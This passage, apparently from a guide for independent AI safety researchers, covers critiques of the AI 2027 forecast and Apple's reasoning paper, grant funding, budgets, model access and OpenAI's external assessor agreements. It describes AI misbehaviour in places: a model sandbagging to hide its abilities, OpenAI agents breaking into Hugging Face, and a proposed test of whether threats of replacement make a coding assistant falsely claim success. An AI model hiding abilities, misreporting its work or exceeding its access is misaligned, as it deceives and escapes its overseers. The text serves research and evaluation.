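The forecast was not very solid if checks by a few people could move it this far. The forecasters regard revisions of this size as normal in a young field, and point out that a 30% chance is still substantial. Their personal views had never depended on the model alone. When AI 2027 came out, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 for a superhuman coder, and Lifland's was 2030. They have since noted on the website that the forecast relies heavily on intuition, and that 2027 was their single most likely year but their medians were somewhat later. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview from August, Lifland agreed with the host that the general trajectory in AI 2027 was meant seriously, but that many of its concrete details were unlikely.

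People praised some parts of the critique and objected to others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, was grateful for its substance but thought it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. He and a commenter on his analysis who had helped make AI 2027 both disliked the word "bad" in the critique's title. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply, called the investigation "phenomenal" but found titotal much too confident about what followed from it.

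titotal's conclusion was that people should not base life decisions on such models, as some had done with AI 2027. Lifland answered with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. Whoever ignores AI in making that decision is in effect assuming that AI won't change the legal profession soon. He is right that people can't avoid making some assumption. But his example supports making a rough guess and stating it openly, which is compatible with titotal's complaint that the graphs and code made a guess look like a measurement.

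### A joke reply to Apple

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They used puzzles because these can be made harder step by step without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present.

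The researchers ran each model 25 times at each level of difficulty. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. The models also began to write less as they approached that size, although they were well below their length limit. Newspapers including the *Guardian* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered the paper.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to Apple's paper, is dated 10 June, at most ten days after that paper came out. Alex Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had the idea, ran the experiments and noticed the main mistake in River Crossing. Anthropic's model Claude Opus did most of the writing. The reply was a joke, so Lawsen probably wrote it outside his job, which would make him an independent researcher.

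The first version listed "C. Opus" as an author. Lawsen later removed the name because the preprint server does not allow AI models as authors. Some readers missed the joke. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models* (2025) described C. Opus as "of" Anthropic and added that the name might refer to the model. 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) described the reply as a detailed rebuttal by a researcher, and VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* presented it as a new paper in the debate.

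Lawsen then explained that he had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. He had expected readers to recognise the satire, and The Decoder quotes him as saying that going viral was "kind of scary". According to a passage from his account in Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, he realised he had "messed up" when a researcher in the field told him that they regularly had to review conference submissions of about this quality.

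The reply kept spreading after the correction, and Gary Marcus complained in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that many people were still sharing it as a convincing refutation. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, had defended Apple's paper, so he had reason to enjoy the embarrassment. His post does not mention the impossible puzzles that Lawsen had found. Critics who could dismiss the whole reply as a joke could easily overlook the part that was correct.

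### Which of Lawsen's points survived

The criticism of the River Crossing test held up. Apple's researchers used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible for six or more pairs, and they counted the models' failures on those puzzles as failures of reasoning. Lawsen went too far when he wrote that the models had scored zero for recognising that the puzzles were impossible, because he gave no example of a model recognising this.

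His point about the Tower of Hanoi held up much less well. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and Apple's researchers let them use at most 64,000. Lawsen argued that the models failed because the answer didn't fit within the limit, or because they predicted that it wouldn't. In the first version of his reply, he assumed that a model had to write out the full list of moves again at every step. He later accepted that, on large puzzles, models write only the final list, which, at 10 tokens per move, takes far fewer tokens.

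| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one final list | Tokens if the list is rewritten at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 20,160 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,400 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | About 84 million |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | About 5.4 billion |

The explanation looked convincing because, under the mistaken assumption, models would run out of room at seven disks, close to the size at which Apple saw them fail. With the correct count, eight disks take up only 4% of the limit and even 12 disks fit. Most models failed before nine disks, so the limit can't have stopped them, although it would prevent any model from listing the moves for 15.

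Claude's draft had assumed the smaller number, and Lawsen introduced the mistake when he changed it on a reviewer's advice. In a separate error, the first version gave five tokens per move in the text but used ten in the formulas.

In the revised version, Lawsen argued that models choose to stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. His evidence came from a rerun of the puzzle by the Twitter user @scaling01, in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This shows that a model sometimes cuts its answer short, but not how often, or whether it would have got the remaining moves right.

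Lawsen also asked four models for a short computer program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. He reported very high accuracy, but gave no number of trials and said that he couldn't afford enough of them for reliable statistics. More trials wouldn't fix the test's bigger weakness, which is that the models could have written the program from memory without working through the moves. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so they had probably seen many such programs in training.

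Lawrence Chan, who works at METR, made a related argument in a serious post around the same time. According to The Decoder, he pointed out that a model can instantly write a program for the 15-disk puzzle, and asked why anyone should judge a language model without the tools people normally give it. He accepts that the models fail at long lists of moves but disputes how much that matters, and his argument doesn't depend on token counts.

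### The replication

A team of four at the Spanish National Research Council tested both of Lawsen's main points. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reused Apple's prompts with small changes and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of two puzzles. As employees of a public research body, they are not independent researchers, but their study was about the scale of a small project.

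To rule out the output limit as an explanation for the failures, they split the Tower of Hanoi into stages. At each stage the model saw the current position and had to give only the next few moves, but it still began to struggle at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and started to fail at four disks, often because they moved the same disks back and forth endlessly. Answer length therefore explains at most some of the failures, and the models do have trouble following a long procedure.

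In River Crossing, the team used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. This does not completely reverse Apple's result, because the larger boat makes the puzzle much easier. Gemini used the most tokens and succeeded least often on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The comparison with Apple's results is inexact because the team tested a different model and had to estimate Apple's success rates by eye from published graphs. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at such puzzles than the models Apple had used, some of the difference comes from the model rather than the corrected puzzles. Testing those same models on the solvable puzzles would have been more informative. All these results also concern models from the first half of 2025, so they are poor evidence of what current models can do.

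### Comparing the projects

| Project | Who did it, and the money | Method | What held up | Main weakness | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| titotal on AI 2027 | Physicist, in spare time; no funding mentioned | Read the code, rewrote it as equations, ran it backwards | A bug worth nine months; the data fit many curves | A few factual slips | Corrections, a $500 payment and a revised forecast |
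| mambo-12345 on AI 2027 | Reddit user, position unknown | Changed one number in the published code | The superexponential date ignores the starting horizon | Said little about the exponential runs | Prompted titotal to look more closely at the curve |
| Lawsen on Apple | Employee of a funder, probably outside his job; short of money for trials | Checked the puzzles, estimated tokens, ran a few prompts | Some River Crossing puzzles have no solution | Wrong token count and too few trials | Press coverage, a revised version and a replication |
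| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues on Apple | Four employees of a public research body | Ran one model on corrected puzzles | Long answers don't fully explain the failures | A different model from Apple's | Confirmed one of Lawsen's points and weakened another |

None of the authors stated how many hours they worked or what they spent, but the costs were probably small. titotal and mambo-12345 needed only the published code and a computer. Lawsen had to pay for model runs and could afford only a few trials, and his experiment produced the least evidence of anything he did. His discovery about River Crossing required only checking a known mathematical result.

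Lawsen's reply came out within ten days and had the most serious errors, while titotal took more than two months and made smaller ones. The difference could be due to speed, but it could just as well be because Lawsen was joking and titotal wasn't. Their reviewers mattered too. Lifland, who knew the model and had every reason to look for mistakes, checked titotal's draft, whereas Lawsen took bad advice from someone who had read his.

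How accurate a project was also had little to do with how many people read it. Lawsen's joke reached the technology press within three days of its date. Marcus says that about 90,000 people read his earlier defence of Apple's paper. The Spanish team's more careful test could expect fewer readers, since it came out weeks later and found both sides partly wrong. For titotal, the most important readers were two forecasters who could change the model.

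These cases can't show whether work prompted by public debate is faster, more widely read or more often wrong than other work, because all of them answered a public claim. A fair comparison would also need projects that began in curiosity, chosen without regard to how they turned out. The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, by Davies, argues that the scenario cites reports that don't support its predictions. The post has a score of 18 on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared with 286 for titotal's critique, which one of the few commenters on Davies's post pointed to as the more worrying of the two. Most replies to public claims probably get even less attention, and nobody has counted how many of them were right.

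One could test the question by recording, for every post on such a forum over a few months, whether it answers a public claim, how quickly it appeared, how many people read it, and whether anyone later found a serious error. But widely read posts would seem less accurate than they are, because more people would be looking for mistakes in them.

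## Paying for the work and getting access to models

The cost of a small project depends mainly on whether it has to pay for the researcher's time, and then on how much computing the research needs. Some kinds of access can't be bought, because AI companies show their unreleased models and training records only to organisations they choose.

### Where the money can come from

Savings are the quickest source of funding because nobody has to approve the project, but the researcher bears the whole loss if it fails. A full-time job is safer but leaves less time for research. Part-time work is a compromise if the employer allows it and the pay covers living expenses.

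A personal grant pays for time that the researcher would otherwise have to spend working for an employer. Some people live on such grants for years, as Wentworth did, but most grants last a few months. Mentored fellowships usually offer more money in total but accept only a small share of applicants.

People can combine these sources. Someone who keeps a job may need a grant only for computing, which is much easier for a funder to approve than a salary.

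### Funds that pay individuals

For years, the obvious place to apply for funding was the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for the two-month trial described earlier and turned Byrnes down. It closed in August 2026. According to EA Funds, which housed it, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was about $42,000.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons for closing the fund. Other funders had started large programmes in the same area, and the managers had other work they thought more valuable. The fund's lead also found that some of the most exciting grants, including grants to individuals, took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for the money. An applicant without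 an employer may therefore be more trouble to fund than an equally good applicant at a non-profit.

EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team and accepts applications from individuals at any time. Its grants will typically be below $150,000. It started with only about $1 million and was still looking for donors. The team aims to reply quickly but has not promised a response time, and warned that the first few months would be slower. The new fund has no track record yet, and Giving What We Can declined to extend its favourable assessment of the old fund to the new one, as explained in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

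Manifund gives each of a small group of people, called regrantors, a budget to spend on projects they think are good. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants up to June 2026, worth $5.1 million. Of the 146 made since April 2025, about half were for $5,000 or less, and some only paid for a trip to a conference. One of the larger grants gave one person $32,000 for a three-month move into safety research and software engineering. The average is about $14,000, but large grants to established groups such as Forethought raise it.

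Manifund can pay within days of a regrantor's recommendation, so the hard part is getting a regrantor interested. *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund's appeal for money for that year's programme, lists Joseph Bloom's grant among the early successes. Bloom received $25,000 in July 2023 for six months of independent research, after already working independently for six months. He used the money to release a software library for interpretability research, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund chose the example to persuade donors, so it is weak evidence of what its grants usually achieve.

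A newer platform, grantmaking.ai, offers grants suited to small projects. Its July 2026 announcement, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, offered $5,000 to $50,000 per successful application and did not require applicants to have a legal entity. Grantees had to publish brief quarterly updates. *We're building grantmaking.ai* explains that large funders find grants of this size hard to evaluate cost-effectively, and that the organisers wanted to decide within weeks. Manifund handles the payments, which have included $12,000 for a study of language models' personas and $50,000 for a project called the AI Safety Stack. The organisers hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well.

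Lightcone Commons is a larger platform on which several funders share the cost of projects. It planned to distribute about $20 million in its first round and hoped to run one every three months. Individuals can apply, and the Long-Term Future Fund sent the platform most of its open applications, with the applicants' consent. About $2.8 million of the old fund's remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons.

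Coefficient Giving has a programme for individuals who want to develop or change their careers. It accepts applications at any time and aims to review them within six weeks. In May 2026, it began evaluating them jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and similar grants, and expected to do so for several weeks. The programme is better suited to building skills than to a study meant mainly to answer a question.

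Coefficient Giving's other calls for proposals have also been open to individuals. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* describes one for work that builds the field's capacity, such as courses and online infrastructure. *Request for Proposals* lists another, for AI governance, that closed in January 2026. Coefficient Giving's average grant is around $300,000, though it also considers small ones.

| Source | Position in 2026 | Usual size | Time to a decision |
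|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Closed in August | About $42,000 on average | A median of 29 days in 2022–23 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Open | Below $150,000 | No promise yet |
| Manifund regrantors | Raising money for the year's programme | Often $5,000 or less | Depends on the regrantor, then days to pay |
| grantmaking.ai | First round in July | $5,000 to $50,000 | Weeks |
| Lightcone Commons | First round of about $20 million | Varies | Rounds planned every three months |
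| Coefficient Giving, career grants | Open all year | Varies | Aims at six weeks |

### The chance of getting a grant

Past acceptance rates vary too much to be a good basis for planning. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog Astral Codex Ten, which gives grants to projects on any subject, funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6.4%. The blog told rejected applicants that it had turned down many great ideas, sometimes because it lacked money or couldn't evaluate them in enough depth.

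Applying to several funds probably helps less than it would if they decided independently, because some people are involved in more than one. Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch reviewed the grantmaking.ai round, and all three are also Manifund regrantors. Oliver Habryka managed grants at the Long-Term Future Fund and started Lightcone Commons. If four funds each accepted 10% of applicants and decided independently, someone who applied to all four would have a 34% chance of at least one grant. The real chance is probably lower, because one person's unfavourable opinion can affect several applications.

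Delays also cost money. For its early 2025 round, the Long-Term Future Fund set a deadline of 15 February, promised replies by 31 March and expected to pay most grants by 30 April. An applicant who met the deadline might have had to live for ten weeks without the grant. It's safer to apply while still employed and start the research only when the money arrives.

### Where the funders' money comes from

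Much of the new money for AI safety comes from people who own shares in AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) linked the next wave of funding to the stock-market listings of two such companies. Anthropic has since gone public, as Austin Chen, one of Manifund's regrantors, notes in his November post.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how exposed safety funders are to a crash. He suspects that some of the older donors also have much of their wealth in AI. When he asked how likely leading companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years, one person passed on Claude's estimate of 10% and said they would have guessed higher. These are offhand guesses, but a researcher who plans to live on grants for several years should take the risk seriously.

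This also creates a conflict of interest. A study of Anthropic's models that Anthropic employees paid for may be sound, but readers should know who paid. Personal connections can create conflicts too. A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's closing post expected many grants to go to friends and former colleagues of the people awarding them. The commenter thought this was inevitable in such a small field and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

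### Funds that suit institutions

Some of the largest programmes are a poor match for a person working alone. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, offers £50,000 to £1 million per project, so even its smallest grant is more than most three-month projects need. In the first round, the institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions, invited 101 full applications and funded 60 projects, a success rate of about 7%. Since the institute counts applicants by institution, someone without one may want to ask whether they are eligible before writing a proposal, or look for a university researcher to apply with.

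The AI Safety Fund also makes large grants. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 grantees, including Apollo Research and the California Institute of Technology, shared more than $5 million, an average of about $460,000. The fund asked for proposals on particular topics, such as biosecurity and the evaluation of AI agents, so an applicant would need a project on one of those topics and the ability to manage a large budget.

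A researcher without an institution can sometimes use a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives a grant on the researcher's behalf, pays it out and keeps the accounts. Sponsors commonly take a percentage of the grant. Lightcone Infrastructure's 2023 announcement, *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, offered successful applicants this service through Hack Club Bank. Manifund does much the same for grantmaking.ai.

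Virtual institutes, such as the Ronin Institute in the United States, also offer an affiliation. They are non-profits without a campus, and their members work from home. Some can apply for and administer grants that require an institution. A funder may still reject the institute, so it is worth checking with both the institute and the funder before spending weeks on an application. Membership doesn't provide a salary or a supervisor.

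### Tax, insurance and visas

Independent researchers have to pay the tax that an employer would normally deduct, and cover the employer's share of social insurance as well as their own. In the United States, self-employment tax is 15.3% of 92.35% of profit, or about $2,120 on a profit of $15,000, in addition to income tax. Whether a grant counts as self-employment income depends on its terms, so it's worth asking the funder how it will report the payment and checking with an accountant.

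Americans who leave a job often lose their health insurance. This matters less in countries with public healthcare, but the self-employed may still have no sick pay. A researcher who gets ill halfway through a three-month grant has to finish late or return some of the money.

Many work visas tie a person to one employer, so leaving a job to do independent research could mean leaving the country. Fellowships sometimes help with visas. MATS's *Winter 2026* program offered J-1 visas, which are for exchange visitors, to participants coming to the United States, but no visa support for its London office. Those terms applied to an earlier round and may have changed.

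### A three-month budget

The budget below is for a self-employed American who wants to test whether small changes in wording affect a model's behaviour. The prices are assumed round numbers that show how to do the calculation, and a real budget would need current quotes.

The study has 200 questions, each in four versions, and the researcher puts every version to the model ten times. That makes 8,000 calls. If each call sends 2,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, the study uses 16 million input tokens and 8 million output tokens. At $5 per million for input and $25 per million for output, it costs

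16 × $5 + 8 × $25 = $280.

Pilot runs and mistakes will probably bring the total to about three times this amount. The budget also includes 300 hours on a rented processor, at $3 an hour, to repeat the test on a small open-weight model.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Living costs | $3,500 a month | $10,500 |
| Health insurance | $500 a month | $1,500 |
| Tax | 20% of $15,000 in pay | $3,000 |
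| Rented processor | 300 hours at $3 | $900 |
| API use | Three rounds at $280 | $840 |
| Reserve | 10% of the items above | $1,674 |
| **Total** | | **$18,414** |

More than four-fifths of the money pays for the researcher's time. Someone who kept a job and worked in the evenings would need only about $1,900, for computing and its share of the reserve. A typical Manifund grant would cover that. AI assistants can also reduce the number of weeks the work takes, which would save far more than they cost.

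The computing cost depends heavily on the research question. Suppose the researcher instead tested an AI agent on long tasks, using about 1,000 runs, as METR does for one evaluation. An agent rereads its earlier work many times, so each run might take in a million tokens and write 50,000. At the same prices, a run would cost $6.25 and the whole test $6,250. Companies often charge less for text that a model has already processed, which could reduce the bill considerably, but one failed test could still use up a small grant.

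MATS offers much more to its winter 2027 fellows. They receive $6,400 a month, or about $17,700 over the 12 weeks, which is nearly as much as the entire budget above. They also get housing, meals and travel. Fellows on technical tracks can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, and those on non-technical tracks can spend up to half that. Over 12 weeks, the technical limit comes to about $44,000, or 25 times what the person working alone planned to spend on computing.

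Fellowships have application deadlines, though, so researchers can't start one whenever they have an idea. Applications for MATS's winter 2027 fellowship closed in September 2026 for a January start, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Some fellows can continue for another six or 12 months. MATS also runs a separate residency for experienced researchers, which takes up to 30 people a year in three rounds. Applications for the winter round closed at the end of October.

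### What each level of access allows

Researchers can study a model by sending it text through an API, downloading its weights, or using a company's internal records. Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, shows how much their conclusions depend on the access they have.

With an API, a researcher can ask a model the same questions under different instructions and count how often its score drops. This can show that the model underperforms in certain situations. Finding out why is much harder, because the researcher sees only the text the company returns, which may not include the model's full reasoning. The company can also change or withdraw the model before anyone repeats the test.

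With downloaded weights, the researcher can examine the numbers the model computes as it answers. If these reliably reveal the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, the model probably had the information and didn't use it. The researcher can also retrain the model on similar questions to see how quickly the missing ability returns. Anyone can repeat the experiment later on the same version. But developers who release weights often keep the training data private, so the researcher may not learn what caused the behaviour.

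A company's staff can look at checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. They can find out when a behaviour first appeared and whether the training rewarded it. They may also have records of what the model did in everyday use inside the company. Outsiders need the company's permission to see any of this, however much funding they have.

| Access | Questions it can answer | Main limit |
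|---|---|---|
| API | How often does the model do this, and under which instructions? | The cause is mostly guesswork |
| Downloaded weights | What happens inside the model, and what changes after retraining? | The model may differ from the leading ones |
| Internal checkpoints and data | When did the behaviour start, and did training reward it? | The company decides who may look and what they may publish |

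### How far open-weight models lag behind

Independent researchers can study the inside of a model only if its weights are public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the leading ones by about four months. Someone who chooses the best open-weight model, works for three months and spends a month on the write-up will publish results about a model that is by then roughly eight months behind the best.

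If the time horizons METR measures double every 131 days, the middle of the three rates discussed earlier, they grow about 3.6-fold in eight months. By then, a test that was hard for the model in the study may be easy for the leading model.

The four-month lag between the leading closed models and open-weight ones affects some conclusions more than others. If an open-weight model can do something dangerous, the leading models can probably do it too, at least with their safeguards off. If it can't, that is only weak evidence that the leading models can't. Findings about what a model tends to do or not do are harder to apply to other models, because companies train their models differently.

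The four-month estimate is also for the best open-weight models, which may need several expensive processors to run. The small model in the budget above would be further behind. A reasonable compromise is to study the mechanism in a small model and then use an API to check whether the same behaviour appears in a leading one.

### Free access and suspended accounts

Companies sometimes give researchers free access. OpenAI is giving 100,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT's most advanced models, but the offer is for academics, and a chat subscription is less useful for experiments than an API. OpenAI and Anthropic have also run programmes that give outside researchers API credits. Anyone who accepts these should disclose them.

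Safety researchers can lose access to a model in the middle of a study if the company suspends their account. They often need to find out whether a model will help with a crime or whether someone can get around its safeguards. Their requests may look just like those of a person who wants to cause harm, and the company's terms may forbid them.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to protect good-faith research by promising not to sue researchers who followed reasonable rules, such as reporting problems responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Since a company can't easily tell researchers from other users, the paper suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants, or that companies could offer a proper appeals process.

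A company would give up little by making the legal promise, because it could still sue anyone who acted in bad faith. The promise about accounts is harder to carry out. A company that exempts people from its safeguards risks helping an impostor, and one that relies on universities to check identities leaves out most independent researchers.

In October 2024, the US government rejected a related request from researchers, who wanted an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks so that they could test AI systems for bias and other problems. The Copyright Office concluded that the main obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, not this law. In 2025, many of the people who had proposed the safe harbour published another paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard reports of AI flaws and a shared system for passing them to every company affected.

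In the meantime, an independent researcher can reduce the risk by reading the company's current terms, asking permission in writing and saving every output as it arrives. The researcher can also develop risky-looking prompts on an open-weight model and send only the final set to the company.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Since 2024, access has changed most for organisations. OpenAI was already inviting outside experts to test its models, as it explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to do the same, with "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

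According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor's access depends on its task. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms in detail.

Apollo Research has the broadest assignment. Six people will spend four months checking four claims about OpenAI's models: that training gave them no incentive to work against their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that the models haven't attempted it when used inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. An outsider with an API could examine part of the second claim, but checking the first and third requires OpenAI's own records.

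METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of the systems that monitor models, still depends on agreeing its scope. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and a longer visit is planned for early 2027. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

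The publication rules also differ. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Transluce can't publish results about models available only inside the company, which could leave out the most important ones.

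### Objections and OpenAI's reply

Critics mainly object that this isn't what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has a list of approved employees, and if anyone else approaches its team, it must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This will discourage employees who want to report a problem privately.

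Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In October, METR had proposed a much broader assessment, with almost the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to less. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

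Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the terms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. The three know the company well but have reason to be angry with it, and the owner of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI. However, readers can check the researchers' main complaint against the published terms, which clearly offer narrower access than an employee has.

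OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurances, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and request an official statement about things they learn informally.

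The agreements still give outsiders significantly better access than they had before. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI and eventually got six. It had so much material to read that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one investigator described as often wrong or overconfident. Six people with four months can do much more. But a short, agreed assessment is likely to miss problems that nobody thought to include in its scope, which an employee free to browse the company's records might find.

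### What remains open to individuals

None of this gives an independent researcher access. OpenAI made its agreements with organisations, which can provide several staff for months and handle confidential material securely. Someone who wants to study a leading company's checkpoints will probably have to join an assessor or the company itself.

The published reports will give outsiders more information to use. Apollo has promised to describe its methods and list the questions it couldn't assess. If it tests a publicly available model, someone with API access may be able to repeat part of the test. A person who doesn't program could compare the final reports with Altman's pledge and the November terms. OpenAI says some outside assessments need on-site access to sensitive systems, while others mainly test released models or review public documents. An independent researcher can test released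 models or review public documents on a small project's budget.

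## Carrying out the project alone

Independent projects often go wrong in the way Hobbhahn described, with a question that keeps shrinking and a write-up that is unfinished when the grant ends. This can happen to a capable person with a good idea. A manager usually arranges criticism and deadlines for employees, but someone working alone has to ask for them. Hobbhahn thinks many newcomers don't know they can ask, or are afraid to.

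Spending more time on a project doesn't reliably help. One former software developer spent 453 hours over 10 to 12 months on a project that began at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers. The team got a paper into a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but the developer thought the months after the camp had added little. The developer also won a bounty from the UK's AI Security Institute with an evaluation that took about three weeks to build.

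### A plan, a critic and a date for stopping

Hobbhahn recommends writing a two- or three-page document before starting. It should state the project's goal, explain how reaching it would help, list the concrete steps and relate the work to earlier research.

Suppose a researcher suspects that threats make an AI coding assistant dishonest. The researcher could give the assistant programming tasks it can't complete, tell it in half the runs that failure will get it replaced, and count how often it falsely claims success. An experienced reader of this plan might notice within minutes that the threat also makes the instructions longer and more emotional, so a difference in the rate of false claims could have several causes.

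Criticism of the plan is most useful after the researcher has looked for problems alone, but before they spend weeks on an approach that a reader might know won't work. Senior people are busy, so Hobbhahn suggests expecting no more from them than a judgement on whether the project is worthwhile and whether one person could do it.

A collaborator can catch mistakes throughout the project. The two might have a short call each month, work together daily, or do something in between. The researcher has to seek out a collaborator, because people rarely announce what they are working on. Hobbhahn also advises applying to group programmes even when the chance of getting in is low.

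He recommends promising from the start to publish an answer, even if the answer is that nothing worked. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) does this for projects from a sabbatical spent learning AI safety. One project adapted code from a study of how language models add numbers to see whether the models multiply in a similar way. Negative results like these can save other people from repeating the attempt, and they show an employer more than a gap in a résumé would.

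The plan also needs stopping dates, since no supervisor will end a hopeless project. Hobbhahn asks himself how likely further work is to change his final decision. He often realises early that a project wouldn't be worth much even if it succeeded, and drops it. In a 12-week project, the researcher could decide in advance to change the question if a pilot hasn't produced a usable measurement by the end of week 3, which would leave nine weeks for the new question, and to stop collecting data after week 8. Narrowing the question as late as week 10 usually leads to the unfinished write-up that Hobbhahn describes.

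### Isolation and slow feedback

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) is a programmer's account of a four-year attempt to become a researcher while living in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. The programmer had funding for nine months of that time but rarely met anyone else in the field. The programmer wrote that software either works or it doesn't, whereas research always left doubts about its usefulness.

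In the comments, the programmer wished for a patient mentor with time for a weekly video call. The programmer thought a good mentor would have recommended studying machine learning for a year or two before trying to do research or get a job. The programmer had also moved from one area to another, and so started each project from nothing. Working alone was unpleasant, and it also let the programmer follow a poor strategy for years.

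Living near other researchers isn't enough to solve the problem. After nine months of study and a few months of research, an independent researcher in London found it hard to build research skills without feedback from more experienced people. The researcher's ideas developed so slowly that it was hard to know whether to continue with one or try another. *My first year in AI alignment*, an account of 2022, suggests that many people who try independent research face the same lack of structure and information.

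Some people avoid feedback they could get. The founder of a start-up for automating safety research kept most of the work private because it never seemed ready. A friend who finally tried the app couldn't work out how to use it. By contrast, *Research Without Permission* describes posting ideas in online AI communities and valuing the criticism because it came from strangers who had no reason to be kind.

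These accounts can't show how common the problem is, since people who were content to work alone had less reason to write about it. But a regular call takes little effort. Two independent researchers could agree to show each other one result every week, even if it is a failure.

### Guarding against one's own convictions

Summerfield and colleagues are concerned that worried researchers over-interpret ambiguous behaviour. This concern is especially relevant to someone working alone, because nobody else reads the transcripts. The researcher in the example expects threats to cause dishonesty, and so could easily read a vague reply as a lie.

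Preregistration means publishing the question, method and planned analysis before seeing the data. The Open Science Framework, a public website, hosts such plans for free. The researcher would state how many runs there will be, what counts as a false claim of success, and which comparison will decide the question. The researcher can run a pilot first, as long as its runs are left out of the final count. The researcher can still report an unexpected result, but should label it as something to test in a new study. Preregistration can't fix a bad design, since a researcher can also register a misleading comparison.

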